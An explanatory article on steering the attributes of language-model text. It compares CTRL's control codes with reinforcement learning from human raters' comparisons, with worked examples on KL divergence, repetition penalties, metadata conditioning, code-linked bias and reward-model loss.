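# Control codes and reinforcement learning from human raters as ways to steer the attributes of language model text

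## Two ways to make a model write with a chosen attribute

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing concerned with making a language model produce text with a property the user picks, such as a positive mood, a given topic or a formal style. Such a property is usually called an *attribute*. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into those that train the model and those that intervene while it generates text.

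Two of the training methods appeared in September 2019. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research trained a model on text with labels that a user could later set. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI fine-tuned an existing model by reinforcement learning, using a reward learned from people's judgments.

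The word "attribute" can be used narrowly or broadly. Liang and colleagues use it only for abstract qualities like sentiment, style and topic, and put length under "content control" with formats and required keywords. The broader use includes length and is more convenient, since a label for length works the same way as a label for sentiment.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text x gives the probability of the text:

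p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A program writes by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. Keskar and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra but some on Melbourne, Sydney and Darwin, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong city. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Below 1, the likely tokens gain at the expense of the unlikely ones, so a split of 80 to 20 between two tokens becomes about 88 to 12 at temperature 0.7.

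The probabilities come from training. Pretraining runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues the training with less text or a different objective. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned in both ways. They started from GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI had pretrained on web pages, fine-tuned it on books by next-token prediction, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

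### Why the plain model has no setting for mood

A generative language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x, but controlling an attribute a, such as sentiment or topic, requires p(x|a), the probability of the text given that attribute (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models*). The learned distribution includes cheerful and grim texts in whatever proportion the training data held them, and it has no separate term for the attribute.

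The user can change the prompt, the text that the model continues. A more cheerful prompt makes a more cheerful continuation more likely. But Keskar and colleagues call prompts only a "rough guide", and if the user wants to continue a page of somebody's novel, rewriting that page defeats the purpose. Asking for the attribute directly does not help much either if the model has had only pretraining, because such a model treats a request as more text to continue. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governorship of Florida, an internet gambling act and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training in answering people, gave a concise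 two-sentence completion and stopped.

Most people in 2026 use models of the second sort, which they can ask directly for a happy ending. To test how reliably such requests work, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked three small instruction-following models for stories at a stated level of formality between 0 and 1, scored each story with a classifier, and told the model when it had come out too formal or too informal. They counted a model as fully controllable if, from at least 90% of conversation openings, the full set of requests could produce every level of formality to within 0.1. None of the three met this standard within five turns when given only the request, but two did when the prompt also included five worked examples. Larger models covered more of the range, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, where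 random guessing would miss by 0.33. The experiment shows that asking a model for an attribute doesn't always produce it dependably, though it is weak evidence about the much bigger models that commercial services run.

### One story, two methods

Ziegler and colleagues print a story excerpt that makes a good test case. Pearl and two companions, who want to help some frightened villagers, walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The task is to continue the story in a positive mood. Before reinforcement learning, the model writes neutral continuations in which Pearl introduces herself and her friend Mike, or someone asks whether he can help.

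Control codes steer a model through labels in its training data. A *control code* is a token or short string that comes before a text in training, and that the user supplies at generation time to get text of that kind. Suppose someone puts "Mood: happy" or "Mood: grim" in front of each story in a large collection. The model still trains by next-token prediction, but it now always conditions on the code as well as the preceding text. The result is a *conditional language model*, which gives p(x|c), the probability of a text x given a code c. To continue Pearl's story happily, the user types "Mood: happy" and then the excerpt; to get the grim version, the user changes "happy" to "grim". The closest thing in CTRL is a code for product reviews followed by a star rating, where "5.0" yields praise for a hair product and "1.0" a complaint about a flimsy case. CTRL's code for books doesn't take a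 rating or mood, so Pearl would need a newly labelled collection of stories.

Training with a learned reward relies on human judgments of the model's output instead of labels on the training text. A *rater*, a person paid to judge model outputs, reads the excerpt with four continuations sampled from the model and picks the most positive and happy one. Each choice is a *comparison*. The instructions told raters to consider the characters' feelings, the narrator's tone and how happy or sad the events are, and to count sexually explicit or offensive continuations as very negative however upbeat they were. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from the comparisons to predict, as a number, how raters would judge any continuation. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write continuations, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's parameters so that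 high-scoring continuations become more likely. Afterwards the user supplies only the excerpt, with no control code. In one sample from the tuned model the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them"; in another his eyes twinkle as he listens. Raters preferred the tuned model's continuations by a wide margin, though somebody smiles in all three of the samples printed beside the excerpt.

### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

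In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes how it acts to get more reward. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For text, as Lambert explains, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole continuation, so the policy, written π, is the language model being trained. The *reference model*, written ρ, is a frozen copy of the model from which the policy started.

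The frozen copy is needed because a reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy trained only to maximize its score will produce bad text that scores well. Training therefore subtracts a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grows as the policy moves away from the frozen copy. When Ziegler and colleagues removed this penalty in a trial with an automatic sentiment score, the output degenerated into strings of enthusiastic adverbs. The penalty is scaled by a number β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the copy.

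The distance in question is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the two models' output distributions:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible continuations y and the unit is the nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Say that the reference model continues Pearl's story cheerfully 20% of the time and otherwise 80% of the time, and that training has brought the policy to 90% and 10%. Then

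KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.35 − 0.21 ≈ 1.15 nats.

A policy that was cheerful half the time would have a divergence of 0.22 nats from the reference model, and one that was always cheerful would have a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is zero. The order of the models also affects the result, so putting the reference model's probabilities first in the 90% case gives 1.36 instead of 1.15.

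The two-outcome sum is a minimum because it counts the shift from other continuations to cheerful ones but ignores any change in *which* cheerful continuations the policy writes. In real runs, the policy moves much further from the reference model. For sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats over a continuation of about two dozen tokens. A model would diverge this much if it wrote only continuations of a kind that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 tries.

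### Where the methods came from

Learning a reward from comparisons began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A network inferred a reward from the answers, and an agent was trained on that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, a behavior whose reward is hard to write by hand. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 paper on language. The KL penalty came from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. In Lambert's account, the 2019 paper fixed much of the vocabulary that the field still uses, and the same line of work continued through summarization to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

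CTRL seems not to have been the first conditional language model for controlled generation, although *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) credits it with first proposing such models. That paper extends the idea of control codes by putting web addresses before pretraining documents. Two years before CTRL, Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained what they called a conditioned language model on 2.8 million sentences from film reviews. Users could set six properties: theme, sentiment, length, and whether the sentence was professional, personal or descriptive. Keskar and colleagues do not cite this work, so it may not have influenced CTRL. For the practice of putting a code at the front of a text, they cite machine translation papers by Catherine Kobus and colleagues (2016) and Melvin Johnson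 and colleagues (2017).

Their experiment already had a problem that comes with any labelled text, which is that a label may say little about the text it is attached to. Some labels came from the review site and others from rules of thumb, such as counting a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my". To test what the model had learned from each, they gave it real sentences with the wrong label and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well (a perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens). Perplexity was 23.3 with correct labels. Reversing the label for personal voice raised it to 27.5, but reversing the sentiment label raised it only to 24.3, so the model's predictions depended less on sentiment labels. One likely reason is that the sentiment label was the reviewer's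 score for the entire film, copied onto every sentence of the review, so that even a sentence of praise in a negative review was labelled negative.

### Four questions

Human raters or an automatic classifier can judge whether the attribute appears in a text. A classifier is cheaper, but one trained on product reviews may score a scene in a police station quite differently than a person would, so it matters which one judged the text.

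Steered text should also stay fluent and varied. Liang and colleagues give "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" as an example of text that is on topic but not fluent English. Perplexity under a separate language model is a rough test of fluency, but repetitive text is easy to predict and can score well. For this reason Dathathri and colleagues also counted the different words and short word sequences in each passage, and discarded repetitive passages. If Pearl met a smiling constable in every story, the stories would pass on mood and fluency but fail on variety.

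The two methods also require different resources for training. Keskar and colleagues trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on text whose labels were mostly free because they came with the source. Ziegler and colleagues reused an existing model and paid raters for about 5,000 comparisons per style.

Both approaches need more training to add an attribute. Suppose the writer of Pearl's story now wants suspense. If the training data had no code for suspense, someone must find labelled text and train the model again. With a learned reward, someone must collect new comparisons, fit a new reward model and run reinforcement learning again, which produces a second model alongside the happy one. Dathathri and colleagues raised this objection to both approaches when they proposed a rival method that leaves the language model unchanged. They also distinguished between the models that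 the two approaches produce. A model with control codes represents p(x|c), so its user can switch between the attributes it was trained on. A model tuned on a single reward still represents p(x), but the distribution has changed so that it always favours the good mood.

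## Training a model on control codes

A conditional language model needs training text in which every passage has a code. Labeling 140 GB of text by hand was impractical, so Keskar and colleagues based CTRL's codes on structure the text already had: the collection or forum it came from and, for some sources, a star rating, a title or a web address.

### Codes taken from the data

Most of CTRL's codes are *domain codes*, which name a source. Nine of the 50 domain codes stand for large collections or tasks, such as Wikipedia, Books (the free e-books of Project Gutenberg), Reviews (Amazon product reviews) and Links (a broad collection of web pages). The other 41 each stand for a subreddit, a topical forum on Reddit. Horror, for instance, stands for r/nosleep, which collects scary stories, and Legal stands for r/legaladvice, where people ask legal questions. Some domain codes are followed by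 a second code. Reviews takes a rating from 1.0 to 5.0, a subreddit code takes "Title:" or "Text:", and Links takes the address of a page. Wikipedia, Books and News take no second code.

The researchers joined the text into one long stream, put ratings, titles and addresses where they belonged (often at the start of a document), and cut the stream into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens. They then added only the domain code to the front of every sequence, so a passage from the middle of a novel still begins with Books, though the title page may be 100,000 tokens back. If a cut falls halfway through a long review, the second half begins with Reviews but has no rating. Anyone who wants to train on a label such as "Mood: happy" should repeat it in every sequence, since a label placed once at the top of a long story is included only in the first sequence of a few hundred tokens.

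The network has 48 layers and took about two weeks to train. Its vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens was about four times the size of those in similar models, so most common words are a single token and a short sequence holds a fair amount of text. To write something longer than a sequence, the program slides a window along the text, so the beginning eventually drops out of the model's input.

### What makes the model use a code

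The training loss is

L(D) = − Σₖ Σᵢ log p(xᵢᵏ | x₁ᵏ, …, xᵢ₋₁ᵏ, cᵏ)

where k counts the sequences in the data set D, i counts the tokens in a sequence, and cᵏ is the code of sequence k. Take away cᵏ and this is ordinary next-token prediction. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for obeying the code. The model learns to use it only because doing so improves its predictions.

Suppose that after the words "The case is", the next word is "flimsy" in 10% of one-star reviews and 0.5% of five-star reviews, and that the two ratings are equally common. Without the rating as input, a model does best by giving "flimsy" the average probability, 5.25%. When "flimsy" comes next in a one-star review, that model's loss is −ln 0.0525, or 2.95 nats, while the loss of a model that uses the rating is −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats. In five-star reviews, the rating lets the model shift probability from "flimsy"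 to words that customers use more often there.

Without a code, a model has to work out from the text so far what sort of text it is dealing with. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a sum over the possible sources c:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, c) · p(c | text so far)

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, which depends on the text so far. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can put a model into "Reddit mode". With a control code, the user states the source in the input, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

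The same paper works out how much a model can gain from a code, which is the information the code adds about the coming text beyond what the earlier text provides. If the first line of a review is furious, the rating adds little to the prediction of the rest, so training gives the model little reason to use it. A code should therefore have the most effect at the start of a text and less after a long prompt that has already set the mood. This is a problem for someone who wants to continue a page of a grim novel in a cheerful tone. To counteract it, Castillo and colleagues spliced pieces of different documents together in their training data, so that the earlier text became a poorer guide and the model had to rely more on the codes.

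### Setting codes at generation time

CTRL can generate text without a prompt because it can condition on the control code alone. The samples for "Reviews Rating: 5.0" and "Reviews Rating: 1.0", which mention a hair product and a flimsy case, both started this way. In each, the model finished one review and went on to another with the same star rating.

If there is a prompt, the control code determines what kind of text follows it. Given the prompt "A knife", CTRL produced a scene with a scream and a weeping spider under the code Horror, and a four-star review of a kitchen knife under Reviews. "My neighbor is" led to a complaint about jerks under Relationships and to a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal.

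Web addresses give finer control, and they don't have to be real. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address containing a date and the words "us-president-meets-british-pm", then changed only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. The date was 20 September, almost three months after Blair left office in 2007, so the address set the period but didn't make the story true. The site named in the address also affects the text. An address ending in "star-spotted" produced astronomy news when the site was CNN and a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site.

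Some codes also combine in ways that did not appear in the training data. The researchers put the Diet code in front of an English sentence about losing ten kilograms and its German translation, and the model kept alternating between English and German sentences on that theme. They also paired the Politics code with a French title, though they found no French examples in that subreddit's data, and the model wrote a French post about American immigration policy.

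These are all samples. The paper doesn't count how often a code produces the intended kind of text, and it doesn't compare CTRL with a plain model given a well-chosen prompt. Two successful combinations show that mixing codes is possible, but somebody planning to rely on it would want to know how often it fails. (Dathathri and colleagues measured CTRL's accuracy on sentiment a few months later.)

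### Near-greedy sampling with a penalty

Always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, avoids the wrong cities that sampling sometimes gives for Australia's capital, but it tends to make a model repeat itself. CTRL's designers wanted the reliability of greedy decoding without the loops, so they lowered the score of every token that the model had already generated:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / (T · Iᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / (T · Iⱼ))

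Here xᵢ is the network's score for token i, and T is the temperature, which they kept close to zero. Iᵢ equals the penalty θ if the generated text already contains token i and 1 otherwise. They found that θ ≈ 1.2 gave a good balance.

A model choosing the next word in a story might give "Pearl" a score of 12 and "she" a score of 11, so greedy decoding picks "Pearl". If "Pearl" has already appeared and "she" has not, the repetition penalty lowers the score of "Pearl" to 12/1.2 = 10, and greedy decoding picks "she" instead. This is sensible here, but the penalty treats every token alike, including names and function words that a long story has to repeat. It also fails for negative scores, since dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5, which makes the repeated token more likely.

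The sampling method affects control as well as fluency. Fully greedy decoding always gives the same continuation for the same code and prompt. A user who wants ten different happy endings has to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. Keskar and colleagues add that their scheme works only if the model's probabilities are reliable.

### Tracing a text back to a code

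Since each domain code marks a separate part of the training data, CTRL can also run in reverse: given a text x, which code makes it most likely? By Bayes' rule,

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c)

where p(c) is the *prior*, the weight that a code has before anyone looks at the text. For the sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the model ranked r/legaladvice first, then r/personalfinance and r/frugal.

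The choice of prior can change which code ranks first, as a made-up example with three codes shows. Suppose a sentence has a probability of 60 units under Legal, 30 under Finance and 10 under Links (the real values are tiny, but only their ratios matter). With a uniform prior, which gives every code the same weight, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Now suppose the prior is proportional to the amount of training text, and Links has 90% of the text while the other two have 5% each. The products are 3, 1.5 and 9, so Links rises to 67% and Legal drops to 22%. Links ranks first because it has the most training text, even though the sentence is six times as probable under Legal. The researchers found that this kind of prior weighted large domains too heavily, so they used the uniform one.

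Small changes to a passage can change the rankings. "Global warming is a lie" ranked closest to r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop moved it closest to r/unpopularopinion. The rankings also don't measure truth. The claim that global warming is real produced much the same list of forums as the claim that it is a lie, because people argue about both in the same places. At most, the method can identify the kind of training text a passage resembles, not a specific document.

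### What else a code brings with it

A code stands for everything that its texts have in common. Five-star reviews are positive, but they are also short, written in the first person, and about things for sale. "Rating: 5.0" appears only with product reviews, so the loss doesn't train the model to separate these properties. The model learns to write like a satisfied customer rather than to write positively in general. If a user typed the rating in front of Pearl's visit to the police station, the codes might combine, as Diet and translation did, but the model might just as easily produce a review of the novel.

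Statisticians call this confounding. Two properties always occur together, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of them a label refers to. Separating mood from source requires the same mood label to appear on stories, reviews, news and letters. Sources rarely supply such a label, so it would have to be assigned based on the text itself, for example by a human reader, a classifier or a reward model.

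Codes carry social attitudes as well as style. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) measured this in *BOLD* by giving language models 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. They ran CTRL with three codes: Wikipedia, Opinion (from r/changemyview) and Thoughts (from r/showerthoughts). The model's parameters were the same each time, so the differences between the three sets of output come from the code. Their measures included *regard*, a classifier's rating of whether a text presents a person in a good or bad light, and the ratio of male-worded to female-worded texts, with each text classified by its most gendered word.

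| | Wikipedia code | Opinion code | Thoughts code | Real Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regard, African Americans | 25.0% | 34.1% | 32.0% | 13.8% |
| Negative regard, European Americans | 25.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Positive regard, African Americans | 21.8% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| Male texts per female text, science and technology | 8.05 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 6.60 |
| Male texts per female text, healthcare and medicine | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

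Switching from Wikipedia to Opinion raised negative regard by eight or nine percentage points for both racial groups, but the gap between the groups never exceeded one point with any code. The gap between religions was wider with the forum codes. Texts about Islam expressed anger more often than texts about Christianity by 0.7 percentage points with Wikipedia, 2.5 with Opinion and 4.6 with Thoughts.

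The Wikipedia code gave the mildest regard scores, but its texts about science and technology were the most male-dominated, even more so than real Wikipedia text. A user who picks a code for its tone also gets its gender bias.

Dhamala and colleagues suggest that the forum codes are more extreme because social media posts express people's opinions and thoughts. This is plausible, but the prompts may also have contributed. They were the openings of Wikipedia sentences, which suit the Wikipedia code much better than a forum code, and CTRL had trained on Wikipedia. The measures also vary in quality. When crowd workers checked samples, their judgments correlated at 0.91 with the gender measure but only at 0.52 with an automatic sentiment score, and they did not check the regard measure. Across all models and Wikipedia itself, only 6.57% of the texts about professions had male or female wording.

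### Web addresses as codes in newer models

CTRL's designers used control codes to steer the model's output, but in 2025 several groups returned to the codes because labelled text might train a model faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* presents a method called MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). For the first 90% of training, the name of the source website, such as Wikipedia, comes before each document. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents come without names so the model learns to work without them. The loss covers only the document, because training the model to predict the site names slightly hurt its results.

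A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A standard model scored 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion. These are small differences between single training runs. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeated the last tenth of a standard run three times and got averages within 0.2 points of each other. Those repeats shared the first nine tenths of the run, so they don't measure how much two complete runs would differ.

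The cooldown was essential. A model that saw site names throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them. CTRL had no cooldown, but this isn't a problem as long as users always supply a code, as intended. It would be a problem for anyone who wanted one model for both steered and ordinary writing.

MeCo models still respond to site names after the cooldown. On a test of everyday knowledge with no worked examples in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% without a site name, 60.9% with the name of FactMonster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented names suited to each test, such as one for a nonexistent fact quiz, raised the model's average across ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model gained only 0.1 points from them. Putting Wikipedia's name first made toxic output several times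 less likely than in standard, unlabelled generation, as measured by an automatic classifier.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers replaced every site name with a random string, so that Wikipedia might become "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average stayed at 56.7%. This suggests that a code can speed up learning without having any meaning, as long as it groups related documents. Readable names are more useful for steering, because a person can invent a new one and expect the model to interpret its parts. Topic labels written by another language model worked nearly as well as site names (56.6%), but producing them took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training the model itself.

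Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's gain when they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, possibly because their data, models and test software were different. They did find a benefit when they used full web addresses as labels and mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, that model matched the standard model trained on 100 billion on tests whose prompts included five worked examples. Without the examples, the two models scored almost the same.

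Labels for topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", didn't speed up training at all, but they were good for steering. To strengthen their effect, Fan and colleagues computed the scores for the next token twice, with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 0 the label has no effect, at γ = 1 generation with the code is ordinary, and above 1 the label has more influence than it did in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 health prompts for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 8.01 without the label, 8.26 with it, and 9.07 at γ = 1.5. The same three settings made little difference to a standard model, which averaged 7.75, 7.79 and 7.66. But on history prompts with a label for high quality, the standard model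 ended up ahead.

When a code doesn't suit the subject, raising γ further can make the text match the code more closely at the expense of accuracy. The researchers asked why Julius Caesar was assassinated, under the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog". At γ = 1, the model gave fear of his power as the reason, then moved on to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, the reason was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it was that he had worn too much jewelry.

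### When labels in training do harm

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied why labels would help only with long prompts, using an artificial language whose hidden structure they knew exactly. They generated strings from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that replace a symbol with two or three others until only final symbols remain. Each string went through five levels of replacement, and at each level they picked one of two sets of rules with equal probability. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and five labels are enough to identify which one produced a string.

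The researchers trained small models on strings, half of which came with none, one, three or all five of their labels. The other half never had labels. They then tested the models by giving them the start of a string without labels and checking whether the completed string was grammatical.

| Labels shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
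| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained on three or five labels failed almost completely. They recovered with longer prompts, and the model trained on three labels outperformed the one trained on none. Training on five labels gave no clear advantage at any prompt length.

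The sum over sources explains this failure. A model trained without labels has to learn both factors in the sum, which are how each grammar continues a string and how to guess the grammar from the string so far. Labels make the continuation easier to learn but give the model less practice at guessing, so it guesses poorly when the label is missing and the prompt is short. A long prompt contains enough evidence to make guessing easy. Higuchi and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the labels from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, they did no better than chance with the models trained on three or five labels. The average next-token loss was the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the failure.

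This is a tiny formal language, and web text is much more redundant, so the collapse to zero probably overstates the danger, although Fan and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction on real text. The result is reassuring for anyone who always sets a code, because the labelled models had a much lower loss when given their labels at test time than without them.

If the problem is that the model gets too little practice at guessing labels, it can be trained to predict them. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) put labels after the documents, so that the model had to predict them from the text. With detailed topic labels or coarse quality scores placed there, a model trained on 80 billion tokens matched one given standard training on 100 billion. They also found that labels other than web addresses can speed up training when placed before the documents, if they are detailed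 enough. A quality score with one decimal place helped, but the same score rounded to a whole number did not. Using the web address and the detailed score together gave no lasting benefit over standard training.

In the most recent paper in this line, from November 2026, Castillo and colleagues replaced source labels with labels for content. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They discarded the unclear features from a set of 65,536 and grouped the rest by meaning, which left 844 codes with descriptions in plain English. They then gave every 128-token segment its own set of codes, some for features that were present and some for features that were absent. The model being trained receives the codes through a separate channel and also learns to predict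 those of the next segment, so it can supply its own when the user sets none.

These codes tie attributes less closely to sources, because the same feature can appear in a review, a novel or a news story. Having many codes is also meant to save developers from choosing a short list in advance and retraining when something is missing. But producing the labels now takes extra computing. The team reused a small data set for nearly ten passes, which kept labelling to between 5% and 10% of the computing budget. They estimate that labelling a data set large enough to need only one pass would take about half as much computing as pretraining.

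A language model judged how strongly each model's answers expressed the requested concepts. The team's 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than Pythia, an open model of similar size, did with any of four standard steering methods. It scored about the same as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much more heavily trained model steered by a plain request in the prompt, but its answers were worse overall. A version of Pythia that the team fine-tuned on conversations with the concept stated in the prompt scored higher than both, though the team thinks that comparison was tilted in Pythia's favor.

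## Collecting raters' comparisons and fitting a reward model

Few collections of stories come with labels for mood or vividness. Ziegler and colleagues collected raters' judgments for two such styles, positive sentiment and *descriptiveness*, which is how vividly a passage describes a scene.

### From a book excerpt to a comparison

Each query starts with an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The excerpt begins and ends at a full stop, and the reference model continues it for 24 tokens. Most continuations of that length break off in the middle of a sentence, so the program searches for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and cuts the text there. If it finds no full stop, it samples again. Once there are four continuations, a rater reads them with the excerpt and picks one. The program stores the excerpt, the four continuations and the number of the chosen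 one.

The written instructions are only a few lines long. Raters followed the sentiment instructions for Pearl's story. When judging descriptiveness, raters are supposed to consider both the number of physical details and their vividness. The best continuations give a strong sense of how the scene looks, sounds or smells, and details about abstract facts don't count. Raters also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had answered themselves, so the written instructions only partly define the task. Neither set of instructions covers whether a continuation makes sense or fits the excerpt. The researchers relied on the KL penalty for that.

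When raters see four continuations instead of two, they can judge more options for each excerpt they read. One click shows that the chosen continuation beats three others, though it doesn't rank those three. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyzed how the number of candidates affects what a reward model can learn. With more candidates, the winner tends to beat the other text by a wider margin, which makes each comparison more informative, but middling texts are rarely compared with each other. They recommend more candidates when judgments are scarce and fewer when they are plentiful. Their theory assumes that the judge always finds the best candidate, and it reduces each choice to a pair of one winner and one loser, so it only loosely supports the use of four options here.

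### Choices instead of scores

An earlier version of the project asked raters for a score from 1 to 10. A score can carry more information than a choice, but scores made it hard to tell good raters from bad ones. Two careful raters might put the same passages in nearly the same order while one gave scores from 4 to 7 and the other from 6 to 9, so the researchers had to rescale the scores. Scores also drifted during training as raters adjusted to the policy's changing output. If most honest scores are 7 or 8, a rater who always enters 7 looks much like a careful one, whereas a rater who always picks the first of four continuations will match a careful one only about a quarter of the time. In trials on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

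Other research gives mixed support for this choice. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by choosing between pairs and by rating each from 1 to 5. On a scale where 1 means that all the experts produced the same ranking, agreement was 0.795 with pairwise choices and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made many more choices than ratings, but agreement was still higher with choices when the researchers equalized the numbers.

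In machine translation, however, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) found in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* that five-point ratings were about as reliable as pairwise choices and easier for a model to learn from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports reliability of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices, after removing inconsistent raters and outputs that people judged very differently.

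The painting and translation studies didn't have people judge output from a policy that was changing at the time, so they don't test the drift that caused problems in the 2019 project. Ratings are less risky for someone who collects every judgment before reinforcement learning begins. Even so, Lambert describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings often kept as extra data.

### Turning choices into a reward

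The reward model gives each continuation a number r(x, y), where x is the excerpt and y the continuation. For a comparison in which the rater picked continuation b, the loss is

loss = − ln( exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) )

where the sum runs over all four continuations. The fraction is a *softmax*, which turns the four rewards into probabilities that add up to 1. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the rater's choice. (The 2019 paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Anyone who minimized it as printed would teach the model to give the chosen continuation the lowest reward.)

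Suppose that the model gives four continuations of Pearl's story rewards of 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.0, and that the rater picks the first.

| Continuation | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability | Effect of training on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (chosen) | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.529 | up, in proportion to 0.471 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.215 | down, in proportion to 0.215 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.097 | down, in proportion to 0.097 |
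| Fourth | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.159 | down, in proportion to 0.159 |

The chosen continuation has a probability of about 0.53, so the loss is −ln 0.53, or about 0.64. If the rater had picked the second continuation, the loss would have been 1.54, which is higher than the 1.39 (ln 4) that a model gets by giving all four the same reward. The last column shows the slope of the loss. Training lowers a rejected continuation's reward more when that reward is high than when it is already low.

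Adding 10 to all four rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the loss determines only the differences in reward between continuations of the same excerpt. The reward model could give every continuation of a wedding scene a higher reward than every continuation of a funeral scene without increasing the loss. In principle this does no harm, because the policy chooses the continuation and not the excerpt.

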